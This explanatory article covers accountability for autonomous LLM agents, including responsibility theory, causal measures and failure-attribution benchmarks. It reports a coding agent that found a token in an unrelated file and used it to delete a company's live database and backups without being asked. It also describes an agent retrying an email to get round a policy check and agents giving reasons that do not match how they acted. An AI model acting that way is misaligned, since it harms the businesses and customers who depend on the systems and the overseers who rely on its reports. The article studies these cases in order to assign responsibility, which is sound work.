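# Accountability for decisions made by autonomous LLM agents: the responsibility gap and auditable justification trails

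## Agents, the parties behind them, and what it means to answer for a decision

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. An LLM agent is such a model connected to software tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, file expenses and update databases. When an agent makes a harmful decision, such as deleting a database at the company PocketOS, people want to know who has to answer for it. That can be hard to settle, because several companies and people shape what an agent does and often none of them chose the particular action. The agent can also explain its reasons fluently, but the explanation may be false.

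Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be blamed or answer for a harm, but no person meets the usual conditions for either. They disagree about whether such gaps exist. More practical work concerns justification trails, which are linked records of an agent's key decisions and the reasons, evidence, rules and approvals for each. How much a trail can prove depends on the traces an agent leaves as it works.

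### One short task, step by step

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent keeps working toward a goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results, revises its plan, and repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. The definition adds that humans check on the system far less often than it acts. This matters a great deal for accountability because it means that no person approved most of the individual actions.

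*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle inside Codex, the company's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. Before the model receives this request, the software around it, called the harness, assembles a longer text called the prompt. The prompt contains the product's standing instructions, a list of available tools, rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the folder it is working in, and finally the user's request.

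The harness sends all this to the model, which returns a piece of reasoning, with a short summary about adding the diagram, and a tool call. Here the tool call is a request to run a command that prints the README's contents. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model for the next piece of reasoning and tool call. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call: "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

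That closing message only describes the work. The result is the edited file, and a careful reviewer compares the two. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls between the request and the closing message, and when the text grows too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. At a late step, the model may therefore be working from a condensed version of what happened at the start, and anyone who later asks why the agent took that step needs to know which version the model had.

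The loop produces two kinds of record. One is the action log, which records what the agent did: tool calls, their inputs and results, approvals and handovers. For the README task, a decent log would contain the command, the folder, the text that came back and the later edit. Logs mislead mostly by leaving things out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's agent reads customer records and then sends an email, and the log shows both actions. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent tried again with altered content, and a human approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two logged actions cannot tell a routine email from a retry that got round the policy.

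The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, and it is the closest thing an agent produces to an explanation of why it acted. Access to it is often partial. Codex, for example, receives the reasoning from OpenAI's servers as an encrypted block with a readable summary, so a company running the agent may hold only the summary. Even a complete trace would need testing, because the text may not match the process that produced the action. Syed and colleagues list this mismatch among the failures of agents as "post-hoc rationalisation", and researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely stated reasons match the real ones. An investigator can treat a complete and unaltered log as evidence of what happened, but the trace is better treated as a claim about why.

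### The parties and what they control

OpenAI trains the models behind Codex and builds the product around them, and the user may be a programmer working alone. A larger organisation usually involves more parties, with different powers and different views of events.

| Party | Who it is | Typically controls | Typically knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the underlying model | Training, general behaviour, release of new versions | Test results and known weaknesses, but little about any one customer's use |
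| Product maker | The company that builds the model into an agent product | Standing instructions, tools on offer, default permissions | How the product works and why its engineers built it that way |
| Deployer | The organisation or person that puts the agent to work | The task, the data and systems within reach, which steps need approval | Its own rules and customers, and what a mistake would cost |
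| User | The person who gives the agent a request | The wording of the request | What they meant, and whatever the product displays |
| Tool provider | The company whose service the agent calls | What the service does on receiving a call, and what it refuses | The calls that arrive, usually without the task behind them |
| Human approver | The person who accepts or rejects a proposed step | That yes or no | What the approval screen displays |
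| Affected person | Anyone whose interests the decision touches | Usually nothing | The harm, and their own circumstances |

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications. It gives a similar list of parties and matches each with the records it can use to answer for a decision. The developer has evaluation reports and a published description of the model, the product maker has application logs and design notes, the deployer has policies and role assignments, and the professional who checks the output has sign-offs. The review concludes that no single party has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risk.

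Harm can arise where one party's product connects to another's. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. A deployer could wrongly assume that the sandbox covers everything, and harm could follow even if the developer's model works as intended. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes the general point that a well-trained model can still fail because of a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

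The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two settings that make up much of what the deployer controls. The action-space is what the agent has permission to do, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to do it. An agent that can only read files cannot delete any, however freely it plans, but one with permission to delete a database can do great damage on a single wrong input even if it follows a strict script. The framework also grades human involvement, from approving every step, to approving significant steps, to approving only critical ones, to observing while the agent works.

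An approver has less control over an agent's actions than the role suggests. Anthropic reports that people who face dozens of approval requests sometimes tune them out, and its coding product now offers a mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the outset. The user can still step in later but may never look at the individual action that does the harm. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a therapist who supervises several LLMs giving advice in parallel and takes over when one produces an output on a list of red flags. If something goes wrong, the therapist is responsible despite having had little power to prevent it.

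Nobody has settled how to divide accountability along this chain. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want each layer to answer for its own contribution, with documentation, certificates and contracts carrying assurance from one layer to the next, much as in financial auditing. IMDA warns that having many actors can diffuse accountability and asks organisations to define each party's duties. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an updated version goes further by separating the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead makes the coordinating agent software responsible for shielding the user and cleaning up harm to third parties, and gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain of services.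 Most users can see little of that chain, so this final responsibility is more plausible for a deployer with its own engineers than for a customer typing into a chat window.

### Four things called responsibility

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that someone caused a harm, deserves blame for it, owes an explanation for it, or is legally liable for it. None of these implies the others.

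In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Duff (2009) uses the example of a broken vase to distinguish causing harm from deserving blame for it. A child running down a hall knocks a guest into the host's Ming vase. The guest helped cause the breakage but deserves no blame, because blame requires that a person had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the likely result.

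A person can owe an explanation for a harm before anyone knows whether they are to blame. A driver who hits a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation, and the neighbour could fairly object if the driver just walked off. The driver may have a justification, that swerving was right because it was the only way to avoid a boy in the road, or an excuse, that the steering failed even though the car was conscientiously maintained. Either reply averts blame while conceding that the driver had something to answer for. Duff concludes that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harms they cause by innocent accident.

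Duff uses "liability" for the stage at which blame or conviction follows. In the narrower legal sense, liability is a duty to pay, repair or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. In one of Duff's examples from English criminal law, a person who causes polluting matter to enter certain waters commits an offence even if they did not know and could not reasonably have known. Duff finds such convictions unjust, but he notes the practical argument that proving what a defendant knew is slow and often fails, which weakens deterrence. Another of his examples, the Food Safety Act 1990, is less strict. Once the prosecution proves that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, she has to answer for it, but she avoids conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A similar rule is attractive for agents because the deployer holds the logs and the affected person usually has no records.

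All four differ in a version of the email case from Nian and colleagues. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the person who received it complains that it contained private information. Suppose the employee made an ordinary request, but the product maker knew from its own tests that its privacy filter often failed and sold the product without a warning.

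- The employee's request, the agent's tool call, the company's grant of access to the records and the faulty filter all helped to cause the disclosure.
- Blame belongs with the people at the product maker who knew about the filter.
- The company that deployed the agent owes its customers an answer as soon as the complaint arrives, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.
- Liability depends on the law in force, which might make the deployer compensate the customers without any fault and leave it to recover the money from the product maker.

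If the product maker could not have known about the fault, the causes and the duty to answer are unchanged, but there may be no one to blame. The argument for a responsibility gap is based on cases like this.

### Explaining, justifying and holding to account

An answer for a decision can include an explanation of what brought it about, a justification that gives reasons for thinking it right or permissible, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may have acted at least partly to benefit members who hold shares in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. Reducing child obesity would still justify the tax, even though it was not the government's reason, or not its only one.

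An agent's refusal may be correct under the deployer's rules even if the reasons in its trace played no part in producing it. An agent may also faithfully report a bad reason. A reviewer therefore has to ask both whether the stated reasons were the real ones and whether they were good enough.

Objectivists and perspectivists also disagree about what "good enough" means when someone acts on false information. In the encyclopedia's example, a man orders a gin and tonic and is handed petrol that looks just like it. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that he does, given what he reasonably believes. The same problem arises when an agent refuses a refund because a database gives the wrong purchase date. A reviewer can address it only with a record of the information the agent had at the time.

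*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens also requires that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often secure redress without being able to punish anyone. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because a deployer could publish every action log without anyone having the standing to question it.

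A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and judge its decisions. Auditing is the process of doing so. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. By accountability they mean that an auditor can work out whether the system broke any policy and, if it did, who or what was responsible, so their claim is close to true by definition. The claim is too strong under Bovens's definition of accountability, because a court can still summon a deployer that kept no logs and make it answer for their absence as well. But the court cannot establish how the agent came to act, and any penalty it imposes then comes close to "punishment without proof", the phrase Chaturvedi and colleagues use for liability without accountability.

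After an agent makes a harmful decision, the first step is to trace which actions and parties produced it, because judging blame requires knowing who had control and who knew what. Moral judgement comes next, followed by legal judgement, which may reach the opposite conclusion. To prepare for the next decision, an organisation names the people who will answer for it before switching the agent on, settles what justification each key decision needs, and keeps records that outsiders can trust. These steps make it possible to check whether the agent's stated reasons were the real ones, and whether an external auditor, independent of the developer, the product maker and the deployer, reaches the same verdict from the evidence.

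## Tracing an error through people and components

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking, payment and customer-record software to car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the event as incident 1469 and names PocketOS as the deployer. PocketOS and Railway have each published an account of what happened.

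### The PocketOS deletion

Most of what is known about how the incident began comes from the founder, Crane, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage unit that holds a database.

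To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses like a password to access a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know it could also delete storage. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's servers carried out the command without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, by Crane's count, this erased the live production database, which customers depend on, and the volume's backups.

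On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

He also asked the agent why it had done it. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also said it had broken a standing rule against destructive commands. Like a reasoning trace, this reply is only a claim about why the agent acted, though Crane treats it as a confession. The rule it quoted forbids only destructive git commands, which act on the history of a codebase, and the agent itself extended it to cover deleting a database.

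PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane says Railway's chief executive had just told him of the recovery. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data again. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports instead that PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup, with significant gaps. Most likely both happened, with PocketOS restoring the old backup on the Saturday and getting the rest of its data back by the Monday.

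Deletions made through Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before taking effect, and Railway then extended this delay to the older API call that the agent had used. It also delayed the deletion of backups, though it says the customer's backups had only looked unavailable, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

Railway confirms the request, the token on the user's machine, the token's account-wide access and the missing delay. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose. Only the agent's confession supports the claim that it mistook the volume for a staging one. Crane's post reproduces the final command and the confession but none of the steps in between, which a complete action log would have recorded. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies best placed to explain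 why the agent chose deletion and why nothing in the product stopped it.

Crane and Railway also contradict each other about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", with full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be confined to one environment. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but these mostly limit where a program can act, and Crane is partly complaining about what it can do there. Based on Railway's description, a project token for managing the live site's domains might still have had the power to delete the site's database.

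### Who contributed what

| Party | Contribution | If it had been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | Trained a model that chose to delete a volume without asking | An agent that stopped to ask would have deleted nothing |
| Cursor's maker, the product maker | Supplied the software that ran the command | A block on the command, or a pause and a refusal, would have prevented the deletion |
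| PocketOS, the deployer | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it | The agent would have had no key, unless it found another |
| PocketOS again | Had no recent backup of its own to fall back on | The deletion would have cost hours of work rather than a weekend |
| Railway, the tool provider | Deleted the volume at once and issued a broad token from an unclear page | A 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion |

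The right-hand column applies what lawyers call the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the contribution. Here the harm is that rental firms lost their records over that weekend. On this test every party in the table is a cause, and PocketOS is a cause through two separate contributions.

The answers are not equally certain. The answer for Railway is the most certain, because its dashboard already had the delay. The answer for Anthropic depends on the alternative considered. If the agent had asked the user a question instead, the harm would not have occurred, but if PocketOS had used another company's model, nobody knows what that model would have done. The answer for Cursor depends on how the user had configured approvals, which Crane does not report. He quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems,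 but does not say whether PocketOS had switched them on.

Even with perfect information, the test could not rank the parties. It only gives a yes or no, and when a harm requires several things to go wrong together, the answer is yes for each of them. The test is also too broad, because it picks out events that don't look like mistakes. PocketOS would not have lost its data on Railway if it had never become a Railway customer, or if nobody had given the agent a task that afternoon.

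In other cases the test is too strict. Suppose two people each leave a working token in a different file, and the agent would have used whichever it found. If either token were removed, the agent could still have used the other, so under the test neither person's carelessness was a cause of the deletion. This is plainly wrong, and it is one reason philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a test that allows for degrees of causation.

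### Degrees of causal responsibility

The best-known graded measure of responsibility comes from *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. Let *k* be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for a given factor to make the difference by itself. The factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if it is not a cause.

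Their standard illustration is a vote among eleven people. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Under the but-for test, nobody caused the 11–0 result.

A simplified PocketOS case needs four facts, all of them true on the day:

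- M: the model issued the deletion instead of asking.
- C: Cursor ran the command without asking.
- K: a token within the agent's reach could delete the volume.
- D: Railway deleted the volume at once.

The loss happens only if all four hold, so *loss = M and C and K and D*. Making any one of them false prevents the loss with no other change, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1 for each. The graded measure does no better than the but-for test here because it was built for harms with spare causes, and this version of the case has none.

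The result changes if we add an invented fact, U, that the user approves every request without reading it. An approval prompt would then have saved the database only if Cursor had shown one and the user had read it, so the formula becomes *loss = M and K and D and (C or U)*. Making C false now prevents the loss only if U is also made false. That puts *k* at 1 and Cursor's degree at 1/2, and by the same reasoning the user's degree is 1/2. The model, the token and the missing delay stay at 1.

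The score reflects the fact that a prompt nobody reads would not have helped. But Cursor's score has fallen from 1 to 1/2 only because somebody else was careless too. An investigator who read these scores as shares of fault would blame a company less because its customers were careless. The scores also depend on which facts go into the formula, and each party to a dispute will have its own list.

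Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given its beliefs before acting. Suppose whoever saved the token thought there was a one-in-ten chance it could delete volumes. Their responsibility for a deletion would be 1 if it could and 0 if it could not, so their degree of blame is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If PocketOS had no idea the token could do this, as Crane stated, the figure would be 0. If a careful engineer would have put the chance at 0.8, using that belief instead gives 0.8. The difficulty is deciding whose belief to use, which depends on what PocketOS ought to have known.

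### Finding the faulty step automatically

PocketOS had one agent and a single fatal command, so a person could find it in minutes. Many failures are less obvious. Several agents may pass work among themselves for a hundred steps and produce a wrong answer without any error message. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step at fault, a task they call automated failure attribution.

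*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made the first measurement of tracing errors in multi-agent systems. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 such systems working on questions that required web searches, files or code. The systems range from teams that an algorithm assembled, with runs of at most ten steps, to Magentic-One, a carefully engineered system with runs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step at fault in each run, and they were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

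The experts were looking for what the paper calls the decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the mistaken action been replaced with a correct one, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps allowed to adjust. This is the but-for test applied to steps, and it has the same problem with ties, because several errors in one run can pass. Zhang and colleagues break the tie by choosing the earliest error, which makes scoring possible, but the earliest error isn't necessarily the worst.

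They tested three ways of prompting a model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find the error. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases on average. Going step by step was the best way to find the exact step, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

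Part of the gap between agent and step accuracy arises because there are fewer agents to choose from. A run with fifty steps may involve only five agents. On the Magentic-One runs, random guessing scores 12% for agents and about 4% for steps. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason, by picking a harmless step that the same agent took.

Errors are also hard to trace because they pass from one step to the next. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, give an example in which a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the output as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake goes into the final answer. Every step from the misreading onwards contains the wrong town, but only one introduced it. In other cases, an agent may repair an early error, so that even an obvious mistake near the start has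 no effect on the outcome. To identify the step that caused the failure, a judge has to work out what each step received and what later steps did with its output.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give the judge a record of rule violations as well as the run. Their system first turns the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run itself into rules that can be checked. For example, if a shop's database returns a list of T-shirts and the agent tells a customer that there are eleven options, one rule checks that number against the list. The system checks each step against the rules that apply to it and records every violation with its evidence. The judge, a language model, then uses both the run and this record to name the critical step. Barke and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 as the judge on 170 failed runs labelled by hand.

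| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Median steps | Exact step found, judge alone | Exact step found, best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed runs from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench (retail service) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over the Who&When method adapted to their task. The gain over the same model without the record of violations is 2 to 13 percentage points. Length seems to matter more than method. The record can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned all its later steps around the missing file. The judge attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, because the record included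 that violation but not the false assumption.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on the full Who&When dataset among work published by October 2026. Its system maps which steps used information from which others, traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and only then has a model identify the error. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the system identifies the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model reads the log in a single pass, it finds the exact step in only 17.9% of runs. But this single-pass method is nearly as good for someone who only needs to know where to start reading, since it lands within three steps of the error in 68.5% of runs, against 71.7% for the full system. Three steps is a generous margin for runs of ten steps or fewer, which make up more than half the dataset.

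Stronger models help more with identifying the agent responsible for a failure than with finding the step where the error occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several recent models directly. On the Magentic-One runs, Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. These percentages are consistent with 23 and 10 correct answers on a test set of just 28 runs. The paper also suggests that some small models fail partly because their answers don't reflect information present in their internal activations. A simple classifier trained on Qwen 7B's activations found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best prompt for the same model found it in 14.3%.

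Some scores are much higher, but they come from a dataset with known flaws. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know which step contains the error. Deng and colleagues find the exact step in 80.3% of a 300-run sample. But the injection can leave traces that reveal the step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that in the runs of one text-game agent, no reasoning appears after the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues' sample includes runs from that agent, which makes the 80.3% a poor guide to performance on real failures, where the error was not planted.

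An investigator can use these tools to decide which part of a long log to read first. A 53% chance of naming the right step is far too low for deciding whom to discipline or sue, especially since the tools explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

The tools also have to locate the fault in one of the agents' steps, but the agent's behaviour doesn't cause every failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) assembled 100 failed runs for a similar test and set aside 12 for this reason. In Barke and colleagues' retail runs, the most common root cause, a third of the total, was that the agent lacked complete information from the user. The PocketOS log would show a token and a successful deletion, but it would omit the page where someone created the token, as well as the delay that Railway had built into its dashboard and not into this call. A tool that had to choose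 a step would name one of the agent's and leave out the other companies.

Even the choice of which step to blame is open to argument. Barke and colleagues define the critical failure as the earliest one that the agent does not recover from, but they also describe it as the point where recovery becomes impossible. At PocketOS, the earliest unrecovered failure would be the decision to delete a volume. The point where recovery became impossible would be the request to Railway, since the agent could have stopped at any time before sending it. Someone who blames the model's judgement will point to the decision, while someone who blames the missing safeguards will point to the request.

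### Who should have acted otherwise

The parties to the PocketOS dispute agree on most of the causal sequence but disagree about what each party was supposed to do. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway's spokesperson told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint. Internet users put all the blame on the founder, according to the headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.

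Most entries in the table of contributions are omissions, and people single out an omission as a cause only when they expected someone to act. If the rental firms had printed Saturday's bookings on Friday evening, they would have known who was coming. Their failure to do so passes the but-for test as clearly as Railway's missing delay, but almost nobody would list it, because nobody expects customers to keep paper copies in case their software supplier's agent deletes the database. Railway's omission is on the list because a host that already delays deletions in one place could reasonably be expected to do so in another. Abdelwahab's defence is that scripts have long relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests. This explains why the delay was missing, but it is a weaker reason for not adding one once agents had started to use the same API.

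*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* proposes assigning responsibility according to the structure of the chain. Under its Downstream Principle, whoever receives an input is responsible for accepting it and acting on it. Cursor's software did not have to run the command that the model returned, and Railway did not have to grant the request that Cursor sent. The principle stops each company from blaming the one before it, but it still holds both Cursor and Railway responsible, and it gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility as well. It also assumes that the receiver was in a position to refuse. Railway's API received a valid token and a valid command, with nothing to distinguish an agent's bad guess from an engineer's deliberate choice.

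Chandler describes a similar deletion that led to much less argument. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who founded the training company DataTalks.Club, lost the company's production database when a Claude Code agent tried to clear up duplicates it had created by mistake. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent and had let it make a decision he should have made himself. Afterwards he added backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion, but he changed nothing about the agent. It made sense to start with the parts of the chain he controlled, but that does not settle whether Anthropic should have trained the agent to ask first.

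## Whether anyone is morally responsible: the responsibility gap and its critics

Several people could be blamed for the PocketOS deletion because they could have been more careful. Blame is harder to assign when everybody took reasonable care and the agent still did serious harm. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is morally responsible in such cases.

### The argument and its origin

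The term "responsibility gap" for learning machines comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The division is fair because the operator knows what to expect from the operating manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, and so has control.

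Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to passenger traffic. One lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias accepts this excuse. He adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter.

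Matthias also describes programmers gradually losing control. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line, so any error is the programmer's own. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. An autonomous agent acts outside "the observation horizon of its creator", who may hear of a fault only much later. Matthias thought modern societies could not do without these machines and would have to address the responsibility gap through their morals and laws.

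In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and rejected all of them. He granted that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but officers would then "sometimes be held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

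The argument they share has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
2. For some harmful decisions by autonomous systems, no person had enough control or foresight.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So for some of these decisions, nobody deserves blame.

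A responsibility gap exists only if nobody deserves blame for a harm and blame still seems due, as it does when a drone selects a child as its target and fires. When lightning burns down a barn, nobody deserves blame, but nobody feels that someone should. Critics can therefore reject one of the argument's three premises, or accept all three and say that the harm was an accident, like the barn fire.

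### How well the argument fits LLM agents

Matthias's lift was unpredictable because it kept learning after installation. Most LLM agents do not, because the developer releases a fixed version of the model whose parameters stay the same during use. Its behaviour still varies, since each task brings new text and the model's output is partly random. But the developer and the product maker can test that version on thousands of tasks before selling it, which gives them more foresight than the lift's manufacturer had. The deployer also has useful control, since it can rule out a harm by withholding a permission, without having to predict when the agent would have caused it.

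Other features of agents support the argument for a responsibility gap. Nobody wrote the rule that led an agent to a particular step or can read it from the model's billions of numbers. The agent may also act on text from websites and files written by people none of the parties has met. It often works too fast for anyone to intervene, as happened at PocketOS.

Matthias dismisses statistical foresight because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that any particular lift will. That standard is too strict. Drunk drivers cannot predict which journey will end in a crash, but others rightly blame them when one does. Similarly, a developer whose tests show that an agent deletes the wrong file once in a thousand tasks has enough foresight to be blamed for a deletion, even without knowing which customer will lose a file. The claim that nobody had enough control or foresight is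 therefore true of fewer decisions than Matthias's examples suggest. It is most plausible when a well-tested agent with sensible permissions causes a new kind of harm.

Language models make it harder to maintain that a machine cannot deserve blame, because an agent can name the rule it broke and apologise for breaking it. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that AI systems can deserve blame. It notes that some writers on the gap ask whether a machine could deserve punishment, while others ask whether it could owe anyone an explanation. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow, 2025) reports that most people who have considered the matter think machines cannot be moral agents. It adds that this affects when a machine's output can give anyone a reason to believe something, which matters if the output is the agent's account of its own mistake.

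*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives one reason for the majority view. Blame has a point only if its target can feel it in some way, and today's machines cannot. The chapter leaves open whether machines ever could. In a thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly what the cells did, and the chapter asks whether it is nonsense to suppose that the result could feel pain.

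Retraining a model that has misbehaved also looks a little like punishment. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) compares it with retraining a badly raised dog. The dog may behave better afterwards, but its owner has not held it responsible. There is also a practical reason for caution, because the companies behind an agent would be held less accountable if people came to accept the agent's apology as settling the matter.

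### Many hands

It was hard to tell who was responsible for what a large organisation did well before computers made decisions. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that no single official seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1994. In a passage quoted by Goetze, she writes that anyone looking for the person who should answer for an injury finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions".

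The Cambridge chapter's example of the problem is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. According to the chapter, there would have been a responsibility gap if no one had been at fault, but several people were, and the difficulty was working out how much each was to blame.

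In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use the same phrase for a worse situation. They think a company or a bureaucracy can cause harm for which nobody is open to blame, even with no AI involved. Each person does something reasonable, given what they can see, and together they cause a disaster. In their example of a car crash, the car has a driver and an automated driving system, which depends on digital parts from one company, machine learning from another and data from thousands of other drivers. One public agency sets the standards, another licenses the driver, and any of these people or organisations might have a good excuse.

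An investigator needs to know whether the people behind an agent were careless or all acted reasonably. Better records will help sort out who did what when the carelessness is hard to disentangle, but if everyone acted reasonably, the records will only confirm that nobody is to blame.

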